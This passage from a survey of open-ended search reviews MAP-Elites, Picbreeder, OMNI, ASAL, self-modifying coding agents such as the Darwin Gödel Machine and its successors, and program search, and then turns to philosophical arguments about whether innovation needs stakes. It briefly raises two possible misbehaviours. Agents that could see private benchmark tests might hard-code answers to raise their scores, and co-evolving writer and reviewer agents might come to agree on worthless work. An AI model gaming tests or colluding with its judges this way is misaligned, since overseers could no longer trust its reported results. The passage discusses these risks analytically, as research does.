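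MAP-Elites never removes a solution because of its age. In the earlier example of minimal criterion coevolution, P was the only solver that could complete maze B, so the population could lose that ability when P was removed from the queue for its age. In MAP-Elites, P would keep its cell, and could become a parent at any time, until a better solution with similar behaviour appeared. This prevents most losses through age or bad luck.

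In MAP-Elites, an offspring that lands in an occupied cell must still outperform the solution there or be discarded. This is the competition within niches that Clune wanted. In the 2013 niche model, by contrast, the first arrivals keep their places however badly they perform. An experimenter could run both rules on the same grid to find out how much local competition contributes. The grid also limits how long MAP-Elites can keep finding new kinds of solution. A grid of 20 by 20 cells holds at most 400 solutions, and once it is full, the algorithm can only replace them with better ones.

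### People choosing pictures

Picbreeder is a website where people breed images. A network generates each image by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors pick the images they like, and the program mutates their networks to create more. By repeating this process, people arrived at recognisable pictures, including a skull and a butterfly.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared these networks with others they trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The trained networks' pictures were nearly identical to the originals, so any important difference had to be inside the networks. The team could see that difference by drawing each neuron's responses across all the pixels as a separate image.

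The Picbreeder networks tended to represent each regularity once and to keep different features separate. For example, changing a single weight in the skull network smoothly opens the mouth. Similar changes to a trained network usually distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network's organisation to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many places. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that the neurons' patterns in the trained butterfly network were asymmetric and did not reflect the butterfly's main structures.

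Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether this matters for learning. They repeatedly trained networks on part of a picture, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and checked what happened to the rest. Picbreeder networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones, provided the variations suited how each network had organised the picture. In a simpler task, hand-built networks with a similarly clean organisation also resisted forgetting. The advantage evidently comes from the organisation and doesn't require a history of human selection.

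It is less clear which part of Picbreeder produced that organisation, because the comparison changed more than one thing. In Picbreeder, people selected images without a fixed target and evolution added neurons gradually, whereas gradient descent adjusted a network of fixed size towards a finished picture. Kumar and colleagues say they are not arguing that Picbreeder's search is superior to conventional training. They suspect that the fixed target causes the disorder, and expect that evolutionary algorithms with a fixed target would produce something similar. A direct test would use NEAT to evolve networks towards the finished skull and then examine their neurons. Even a clear result would concern targets more than survival, because Picbreeder never tests whether an image is viable.

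### Language models that choose what to learn

People can judge only so many images, so some researchers use language models instead. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses one to decide which tasks an agent should practise. It starts from learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has recently changed. Tasks that the agent always fails or has already mastered therefore get little practice. But the agent may still be improving on endless trivial variations of a task, such as arranging cutlery in slightly different ways.

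OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The prompt gives the goal of learning as many interestingly different skills as possible, describes the environment, and lists the tasks the agent does well and the tasks to judge. The program then multiplies by 0.001 the chance of practising each task that the model labels boring.

The first environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the program always counted as failures. If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 learnable tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice. With the filter, their share would be

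$$\frac{90 \times 0.001}{90 \times 0.001 + 15} \approx 0.6\%$$

Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. They ran each method ten times and reported the median number of tasks learned.

| Environment | Success rate that counts as learned | Random tasks | Learning progress | Learning progress and interestingness |
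|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 20% | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 20% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the filter worked almost as well as an idealised judge that the researchers built for comparison. It also helped when the boring tasks were combinations or renamed copies of other tasks. This shows that a language model can recognise several kinds of trivial task that researchers have planted. Recognising a promising task that nobody has thought of is harder, and the Crafter experiments did not test it.

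Most of the improvement in Crafter came from learning progress, which raised the number of tasks from 4 to 55. A program can calculate learning progress without any information about human taste. The language model's judgement added another 27 tasks. In the kitchen, the language model seems to have contributed more, but there it also proposed the tasks and was prompted to make them learnable as well as interesting. The other two methods drew random tasks that could require up to ten steps in sequence, so some of the gap between 13 and 2 is probably due to the language model's tasks being easier.

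Zhang and colleagues removed the survival part of Crafter, so the agents did not have to find food or fight enemies. The agents still learned dozens of tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether danger would have helped or hindered them, because every version left it out.

### Tasks written as code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the method so that a language model writes each environment as a program. The system works in a loop:

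1. The program picks a task from an archive at random, finds similar ones, and shows them to a language model, which proposes a new task.
2. A language model writes code for the simulated world, the rewards and a test of success. If the code still fails to run after five attempts at repair, the program discards it.
3. Another query to a language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. If the model judges it uninteresting, the program discards it.
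4. A simulated robot practises the task, starting from the skills of an agent that has learned a similar one.
5. If the robot succeeds, the task goes into the archive. If not, the language model can modify the task, and after repeated failures the program archives it as failed.

The system keeps failed tasks, so they can still influence later ones. This is an important difference from minimal criterion coevolution, which deletes any maze that no agent can solve. In one run, a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing anything. Another robot failed an obstacle course, so the model proposed one with fewer obstacles.

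In the run that Faldor and colleagues show in detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model rejected one as uninteresting. The automatic test of success is not very reliable, since it agreed with people's judgements only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks. Each change reduced the variety of tasks in longer runs, which skipped training and assumed that robots would learn every task. Faldor and colleagues report these reductions as significant at the 5% level, but they ran each version only three times. As with the POET runs, that is too few for an exact two-sided rank test to reach that level, so the reported significance probably comes from an approximation.

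They also ran each version five times with real training and measured progress with ANNECS, modified to count only interesting tasks. The full system scored significantly higher than the reduced ones, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. However, a language model decided which tasks were interesting, which gives an obvious advantage to a system that asks a similar model for interesting tasks. Human judges who did not know which version had produced each task would have made the comparison fairer.

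### Searching for whole worlds

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) applied a similar idea to artificial life. Its method, ASAL, searches for the rules and settings of simulated worlds, using a model trained on images and text to evaluate videos of them. ASAL can look for worlds that match a written description, worlds that keep producing new sights, or a collection of worlds that differ as much as possible. The team tried it on five kinds of simulation, including flocking creatures and Lenia, whose creatures are smooth moving patterns. They report finding lifeforms that nobody had seen before, and grid worlds that are open-ended like Conway's Game of Life.

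When ASAL searches for a target, a person still has to write the description. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced ASAL++, in which a second model proposes each new target. This is meant to lead the simulation through a continuing series of new forms.

ASAL replaces survival as the criterion for selecting worlds, but patterns within each world can still survive or die out. A Lenia pattern that falls apart early, for example, will be missing from the rest of the video. If the model scores worlds with lasting creatures higher, the search indirectly favours rules under which creatures survive. The claim of open-endedness also needs to be checked by an observer not used in the search, because ASAL selects worlds that its own model scores as new.

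### What these systems still discard

None of these searches keeps everything. Even OMNI, which leaves boring tasks in its pool, almost stops the agent from practising them.

| System | What loses out | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | robots that behave like others | a measure of difference |
| Niches with limited room | late arrivals | order of arrival and chance |
| MAP-Elites | weaker solutions of the same kind | a performance score |
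| Picbreeder | images that nobody picks | visitors |
| OMNI | boring tasks | a language model |
| OMNI-EPIC | broken code and dull tasks | a computer and a language model |
| ASAL | worlds that score badly | a vision-language model |

Most of these rules are survival criteria in the broad sense, because they delete candidates or prevent them from reproducing. The experiments therefore cannot show that a search could work without selection, but they do show that a productive selection rule can favour candidates that would do badly in nature. For example, novelty search may choose a robot as a parent because it falls over in a new way.

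### Interest borrowed from people

OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and ASAL all rely on models trained on material people produced. Zhang and colleagues present this as the main advantage of their approach, since people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. But natural selection shaped human minds, and curiosity about food, tools, danger and other people plausibly helped our ancestors survive. A language model's judgment that a task is worthwhile may therefore reflect past selection for survival. Picbreeder relies on human interests more directly, because its users choose which images to breed.

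This objection may not matter to an engineer. Language models already exist, and if their judgement is good enough, a new system can use it without repeating the process that produced it. The objection does matter for the theoretical question of whether innovation could begin and continue without survival. Systems that start with human taste can't settle that question, for the same reason that human culture can't.

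The objection applies less to novelty search, which needs only a measure of difference, although a person chooses what to measure. The 2013 niche models select organisms by crowding, without even a measure of difference. But these systems have mostly produced better maze navigation, better walking and more varied mutants, while the systems with the richest results borrowed the most from people.

A sense of interest learned from human writing may also stop being useful as a search moves away from what people have written about. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of their environments, but could not rule out that some resemble ones in the model's training data. They think a growing archive might lead the model well beyond human examples, but have not tested this. Zhang and colleagues expect that a system optimising against any model of interestingness will find tasks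 that score well without being interesting. They suggest correcting the model with further human feedback.

### A comparison that would isolate survival

To find out what survival adds, an experimenter would have to vary it separately from novelty in the same world. This requires four conditions:

| | Random parents | Most novel parents |
|---|---|---|
| **Every creature may reproduce** | drift | novelty search |
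| **Only creatures that pass a test may reproduce** | threshold alone | novelty search with a threshold |

Each experiment so far covers only part of this table. Lehman and Stanley's 2011 maze study included drift and novelty search. Their work on minimal criteria compared novelty search with and without a threshold. Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested Chromaria with and without a threshold, but did not select for novelty. Combining results from different worlds would not fill the gaps, because a maze with an exit and a world of coloured creatures differ in too many other ways.

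All four conditions would need the same starting creature, mutations, population size and computing time. They would also need to remove creatures at the same rate, since faster turnover can itself change how quickly a population evolves. The runs should continue after a creature first reaches any goal, and an observer that played no part in selection should score the results. Replacing the novelty score with a language model that chooses parents would allow the same test for interestingness.

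The most informative outcome would be a survival threshold that helps novelty search but does little when parents are chosen at random. The threshold would then mainly exclude trivial behaviour, as the outer walls of the maze did, and a designer might do the same by building a better world. If a threshold alone kept producing new and more complex creatures long after drift had levelled off, that would be much stronger evidence that survival drives innovation by itself.

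## Self-modifying agents and program search built on language models

A language model can read a program, work out why it failed and write a repair, whereas random mutations aren't aimed at any problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to Evolution through Large Models, a method by Lehman and colleagues in which a model trained on code makes the mutations. In 2025 and 2026, work on Clune's AI-GA plan increasingly used language models in this way. Some systems rewrite their own code, and others search for a program that solves a given problem.

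### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Goedel Machines* describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are almost always impossible in practice for a real AI system. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent with some tasks and confuse it on others.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Jenny Zhang had also led the work on OMNI, and Clune was a senior author of both. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. Each iteration has five steps:

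1. The system draws a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and describes one improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tries the child on ten coding tasks, and discards it if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.
5. Every other child enters the archive permanently. Promising ones take longer tests, which give a more reliable score.

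Step 4 is in effect a minimal criterion. It is closer to natural reproduction than the criterion in Chromaria, where the program created offspring as a reward for planting. Here the parent writes its own child, and the criterion tests the skill needed to do so. An agent that couldn't edit code would have no descendants even if the system kept it, so the criterion mainly saves computing time.

Among the agents that pass, the system does favour higher scorers. The chance that agent $i$ becomes a parent is proportional to

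$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children, while B solves 40%, C solves 20%, and neither has any children. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.047, so A has a 24% chance of being chosen, B 65% and C 11%. The best agent isn't the likeliest parent, and the worst still has a chance. Only an agent that solves every task is barred from becoming a parent, because its score can't improve.

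### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The agents improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. They learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and let a model pick the best.

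The team also tested three altered versions. The first had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. In the second, the original agent made every edit, so better agents never edited the next generation. The third was greedy and always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. It imitates SICA, another self-improving agent, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as promoting its best version to make the next edit.

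| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

Without the archive, the agents barely improved, because each one had to build on the last edit, even a bad one. The greedy version is a fairer comparison, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The remaining third is some evidence for stepping stones. On SWE-bench Verified, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, much like the harmful mutation that led to EQU in Avida.

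These comparisons have two weaknesses. The paper gives only one score for each altered version, though three runs of the full system on Polyglot were fairly consistent, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system used more computation. One run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the one with a fixed editor. Those two versions probably cost less because fewer of their children passed the first test and went on to the expensive ones.

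The experiment supports keeping old agents, including mediocre ones, which a stricter criterion would have removed. It doesn't measure what the survival criterion contributes, because every altered version kept the requirement that a child can edit code.

### How much the scores mean

OpenAI has since abandoned SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and that many of the tests it checked rejected correct solutions. This makes the 50% score hard to interpret but matters less for the increase from 20%, because the first and last agents used the same language model. Better tools might still have helped the model use solutions it had memorized.

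The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so an agent might have raised its score by hard-coding answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the code and logs. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, which suggests its skills were partly general.

Its tools also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, raising two other models' scores from 32.0% to 33.3% and from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each of these gains is about three of the benchmark's 225 tasks and could easily be noise, though Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation too.

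### Successors that change the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for step 2, and the agents could not change them. This works for coding because getting better at the benchmark also makes an agent better at editing itself, whereas learning to write better poetry would not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes improvements into one program, and lets the agent rewrite both.

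They tested this on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each method five times and reported the median score on new tasks.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
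| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the increase came from learning the format. The advantage over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but matching that version without human adaptation is still useful. Both the archive and the editable editor again seem to matter. The agents also invented ways to help themselves improve, such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. When applied to a third task, grading mathematical proofs, the improved editors produced much better agents than the original editor could.

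Zhang and colleagues kept the language models, the tasks and the rule for choosing parents fixed in their main experiments, and they write that the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Successors that change selection or the test

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the combined success rate of each agent and its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as a way to approximate the original Gödel machine, which would value a change for its long-term effects. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 4 of 20, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 14 of 20. The combined rates are 10 of 30 for A and 18 of 30 for B, so B is more likely to become the next parent, although A solved more tasks itself. The method favours agents whose descendants have done well, but it can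 identify them only after those descendants have been created and tested.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this rule and gave the editor more to work with. An agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or see how an agent from another lineage approached a task that it failed. With 200 task evaluations and 24 edits for each method, the results were as follows:

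| Benchmark, 60 tasks | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

Mendel leads Huxley by three tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeat runs. The difference on Polyglot is more convincing. Removing the comparison between lineages reduced Mendel's score there to 74.6%.

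The starting agent used an open language model from 2026 and scored 68.3% before any self-modification, which was already higher than the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent after 80 iterations. The two experiments didn't use exactly the same tasks, but much of the difference probably comes from better language models, which people improved by conventional training.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the test changes because the agents that judge the work evolve along with the agents that do it. On Polyglot, for example, a reviewer agent gives an opinion of each solution before the full evaluation, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains. The criterion can change only between periods. Evolved coders did better than a version of the Huxley machine on two coding benchmarks. The method also improved writing and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly.

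Of these systems, this one is most like the coevolution of mazes and solvers, and it has a similar weakness. On coding tasks, a benchmark with correct answers provides a check on the reviewers' judgments. Without one, writers and reviewers could come to agree on work that nobody else would value.

### Program search by score

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs that solve a given problem but doesn't modify itself. In one problem, the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A person writes a program that checks each proposed packing and calculates its score. The search then repeatedly gives a language model earlier programs, chosen by a mixture of score and diversity, and the model writes new ones.

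AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so other groups have built open counterparts. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) introduced one that rejects new code too similar to existing code and learns which of several language models to use. On the circle problem, it reached a total of 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. On a version with 32 circles, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating AlphaEvolve's 2.93794 with several language models, including a small open one that reached 2.93957. Because the different systems' results are so close, they are probably all near the best possible packing.

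*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether the elaborate selection rules are needed. The first baseline requests many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random subset of those that ran successfully, requests another batch, and repeats this a few times. The second baseline uses a minimal criterion, because any program that runs can influence later ones, however badly it scores. The experimenter uses the scores only at the end, to pick the best program.

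With a budget of $20 per problem, the second baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. This is good evidence that a search can work without ranking when a capable language model writes the mutations. It is much weaker evidence that the threshold helps, because the first baseline had no selection during the search and still matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. The second baseline also showed the model earlier work, which the first did not. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these results might change in a repeat.

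How people set up the problem mattered more than the search did. On the circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, and in one of three runs without them. On another problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested also reached 0.3521. After they rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further gain almost twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Gideoni and colleagues call the current systems a "confined" form of open-ended search because experts still decide what the search can explore.

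### What these systems keep and where they stop

| System | What it keeps | What loses out | Who sets the test | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | all working agents | children that can't run or edit code | benchmark designers | new best agent after iteration 56 of 80 |
| Hyperagents | an archive of tested agents | agents that fail early tests, which score zero on the rest | benchmark designers | improved during runs of 100 iterations |
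| Huxley and Mendel machines | all agents | families with poor results, which get fewer edits | benchmark designers | Mendel is close to the maximum on Polyglot |
| AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve | high-scoring and varied programs | weak programs and, in ShinkaEvolve, near-copies | whoever writes the scoring program | often no further than simpler searches |
| Second baseline | programs that run | programs that crash | whoever writes the scoring program | similar to ShinkaEvolve |

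The agents improved at useful tasks, but a fixed benchmark can't show whether innovation would continue. With a stronger language model, the Mendel agent solved all but seven of the Polyglot tasks (96.9%), and the benchmark can't measure progress beyond those seven. The agents' inventions are also familiar. Programmers already edit single lines, retry after a failure and review one another's work, and the language models' training data presumably describes all three practices.

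The results are even weaker evidence that survival drives innovation. Most of these systems require code to run but otherwise select by score, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did best when it kept agents that a ranking would have dropped. Nobody has yet tested the same language model and archive with and without a survival criterion.

### The AI-GA programme as a business

These agents mostly address the first of Clune's three pillars, architectures, and only in the sense that they redesign the software around a language model. Hyperagents also change how they improve, which is a step towards the second pillar, learning algorithms. The third is generating environments, which Clune considered the hardest part of the plan, but people still supply the tasks for these agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, and letting an agent rewrite the code that trains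 its own language model, but they did neither.

Recursive, a company that plans to build AI that improves AI through open-ended algorithms, has nevertheless raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Its co-founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind. Rocktäschel argues that knowledge is starting to grow faster than people can absorb it, and wants to automate the whole scientific method, starting with AI research. GV, one of the investors, writes in its post *Recursive Superintelligence* that four employees worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Clune, and that the first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs". The company had published no technical results when it announced the funding.

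Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose researchers helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine and ShinkaEvolve, has opened a laboratory for self-improving AI. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms* reports that the company hopes evolutionary search will find better systems in few attempts, so that progress depends less on training ever larger models. In the published experiments, however, the search has always started from a large model that someone else had trained.

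## Arguments over whether innovation needs something at stake

The agents in these coding experiments do not have to do anything to keep existing, because an agent's code stays on disk until the program running the search deletes it, whether the agent solves every task or none. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists argue that systems like this can only recombine what their designers gave them, because real innovation requires beings that things matter to. Their opponents point out that science, art and searches guided by interest all produce new things even though failure is not fatal.

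### The enactive case for stakes

The argument that innovation needs something at stake comes largely from enactive cognitive science, which traces the mind back to the way living things keep themselves alive. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) start from the philosopher Hans Jonas's comparison of organisms and machines. A torpedo that steers towards a target still exists when it isn't running, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps working. A cell's chemical reactions, for example, build the membrane that stops the reacting molecules from drifting apart. Jonas thought that an organism has a concern of its own, to continue existing, because it could cease to exist at any moment.

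Froese and Ziemke use the term "constitutive autonomy" for this self-production under threat, and consider it necessary for a system to have goals of its own. Constitutive autonomy alone only separates events that destroy the system from events that don't. To explain why some conditions are better or worse than others, they add Ezequiel Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity, that the system must detect when it is approaching its limits and act to move away from them. A bacterium does this when it swims towards food before it starves. A robot with inputs labelled "hunger" and "thirst" may behave similarly, but it doesn't need food or water to exist, and the labels mean hunger and thirst only to an observer.

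Froese and Ziemke's argument is about meaning rather than innovation. They concede that the link between a precarious existence and a meaningful perspective does not follow by strict logic, and suggest judging it by how coherent the resulting theory is. To conclude from their argument that innovation needs stakes, one must also explain why having goals of one's own makes new inventions possible.

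### The predefined-space argument

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, offer such a reason. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a living thing meets as it pursues its goals. Engineers design an engine block to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could write a complete list of its uses, and knowing one use doesn't allow anyone to deduce the next. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

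1. A living thing continually produces the parts that keep it going, and it ceases to exist if it stops.
2. Some events therefore help it and others harm it, which gives it goals of its own.
3. Because it has goals, it can recognise new uses for the things around it, including uses that nobody could have listed in advance.
4. An algorithm can use only the objects, properties and operations that its programmer defined, along with whatever follows from them. It works within a predefined space.
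5. An algorithm does not produce itself, so it has no goals of its own and no way to recognise uses outside that space.
6. Truly open-ended evolution requires such uses.
7. Therefore algorithms cannot produce truly open-ended evolution, and only living agents can.

Roli and colleagues compare a program to a set of LEGO bricks. The bricks allow a vast number of models, but each model follows from shapes and joints that someone designed. With sticky tape and a cutter, a child could join the bricks in ways that nobody specified. Roli and colleagues don't count the discoveries of Avida's digital organisms as true novelty, because an organism can exploit a "new" food source only if the programmers made it a possible food source from the start.

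Goals also determine what is relevant. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut, and its only tool is an engine block. Random movements might reveal that the block has hard, sharp corners and can slide to the left, but the robot has no way to determine that only the corners matter. If success takes several steps that are useless individually, the robot has no rising score to guide it, and Roli and colleagues conclude that it would depend on luck. Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) draws the same contrast between algorithms and living systems, which can set their own goals because they make themselves.

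### Objections to the argument

Although nobody can list every use of an engine block, an algorithm might still find a new one. A robot that tries to open a coconut by hitting it against everything in the room doesn't need a list of uses, only a way to tell when the coconut is open. Natural selection also works without foresight. In Avida, a digital evolution platform, even a harmful mutation served as a stepping stone to the complex function EQU.

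Luck may still be far too slow. If a solution takes ten steps, each with a 1% chance of being right, and the robot has to start again after any mistake, it will need about $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, attempts. If it could keep each correct step and build on it, it would need about 1,000. A real archive falls in between, because it also stores many steps that lead nowhere. An animal's needs help narrow the search, but so might a measure of novelty or a language model's ratings of what is interesting. The coconut example therefore shows that a search needs some guidance, but not that the guidance has to come from stakes.

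It is also unclear what counts as predefined. A 1,000-character passage typed with 100 available characters is one of $10^{2000}$ possible passages, all of which the character set fixes in advance, yet it could contain a new scientific theory. Roli and colleagues would presumably reply that the novelty lies in what the words mean to a reader. But then a large predefined space of symbols would not by itself prevent innovation, and their argument would depend entirely on the claim that a program cannot attach new meanings to its symbols.

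The argument combines two obstacles that could exist separately, a predefined space and a lack of stakes. Making simulated creatures maintain themselves wouldn't help if the predefined space is what stops innovation, nor would a richer simulated world help if the problem is the lack of stakes. Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way to be constitutively autonomous. They encourage designers to create conditions in which an agent could form itself, rather than build it directly. Someone could therefore accept their view of stakes and still hope for open-ended innovation in an artificial system.

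Roli and colleagues answer several objections. They say that a chess program's surprising moves were still deducible from its code, and that when a neural network finds a pattern nobody suspected, its designers had still chosen the data and the score. These replies defend the argument, but by their standard nothing a computer produced could count as truly novel, however useful or unexpected. The argument would then be of little use for predicting which inventions machines will fail to make. Roli and colleagues accept that algorithms may acquire impressive and fairly general abilities.

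Roli and colleagues also say that an AI agent's actions do not arise from the "historicity of internal organization". A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that this phrase just means memory, which language models have in their weights and in the text they are processing. That is a fair objection to the phrase, but Roli and colleagues also require the organisation to produce and repair itself, which a language model's weights do not do.

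### Whether a predefined space explains the plateaus

Roli and colleagues use their argument to explain why simulations such as Avida stop becoming more complex. If they are right, a simulation's complexity should level off once the simulation has used up what its rules allow.

Several simulations levelled off long before they reached the limits of what their worlds allowed. Polyworld's creatures, for example, stopped well short of the neural complexity available to them. In Avida, hosts evolved more complex functions when they faced coevolving parasites than when they didn't. The same functions were available in both cases, so a limit on what the hosts could evolve can't explain the difference.

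In other cases the designer's choices did set the limit, as in Avida, which recognised no function more complex than EQU. These cases give good support to a modest version of the argument, that a world with little room for new things will eventually run out of them. Soros and Stanley had already included this idea among their four conditions. The stronger claim, that every algorithmic world will run out however much room it has, goes well beyond what these plateaus show.

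### Why deletion does not create stakes

Froese and Ziemke think that deleting artificial agents that fail would not give them something to lose, because the limits the agents must stay within would still come from outside. They discuss a robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off, an example that Bourgine and Stewart had used to argue that a system can be cognitive without producing itself. Suppose the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must also stay on the left half of the table. The robot now fails whenever it crosses the middle, but the rule makes no difference to it. An evolutionary algorithm imposes its limits in the same way, so deletion could produce a lineage of robots that avoid the right half even though staying on the left would not matter to any of them.

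In nature, too, something can have a stake in its own survival without reproducing. A mule can die, but it almost never has offspring. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more unusual example. In a dusty plasma, charged grains in an ionised gas can form helical structures that disperse when the flow of charged particles stops. The paper argues that these structures maintain themselves in a minimal physical sense, although they have no genes to pass on, and it does not claim that they are alive. By contrast, a soup of self-copying programs has measurable heredity, but nothing in it physically maintains itself.

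The plasma suggests that stakes are not enough for open-ended evolution, because it has something like stakes but cannot evolve. The programs suggest that evolution can at least begin without stakes. The plasma is an imperfect example, since in a laboratory it depends on a voltage that the experimenter supplies, and the soup of programs doesn't prove that innovation can continue without limit.

Hinrichs and colleagues consider it decisive that a simulation can be paused indefinitely, whereas a plasma falls apart without its energy supply. But being able to pause a process doesn't seem to show that nothing is at stake while it is running. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos for years, and some later develop into children who have as much to lose as anyone.

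The source of a goal is not a reliable test either. In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that sets its own daily goals. A language model writes them from the robot's memories, its battery level and a personality described by the user. The goals ultimately come from the user, but animals did not choose to be hungry either. For Froese and Ziemke, the more important difference would be that hunger helps an animal stay alive, whereas this robot would still be the same robot with an empty battery.

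Liu and colleagues also claim that the robot is capable of open-ended evolution if it keeps generating distinct goals and its movements never repeat. That standard is very easy to meet, since two walks down the same corridor will always differ slightly.

### Counterexamples from games and culture

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* defines open-endedness by novelty and learnability, with no reference to evolution or survival. One of its examples is the Go program AlphaGo, which has nothing of its own at stake when it plays. Someone who thinks innovation requires stakes could still reject the definition. They could also point out that people invented Go, which is partly why people find AlphaGo's strategies interesting.

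Human culture shows that innovation can continue without removing the people who fail. A scientist whose hypothesis fails usually lives to propose another, and a painter can throw away a hundred sketches. Roli and colleagues themselves cite Andrew Wiles as an example of creativity. He compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch, and his wrong turns took time but did not threaten his life.

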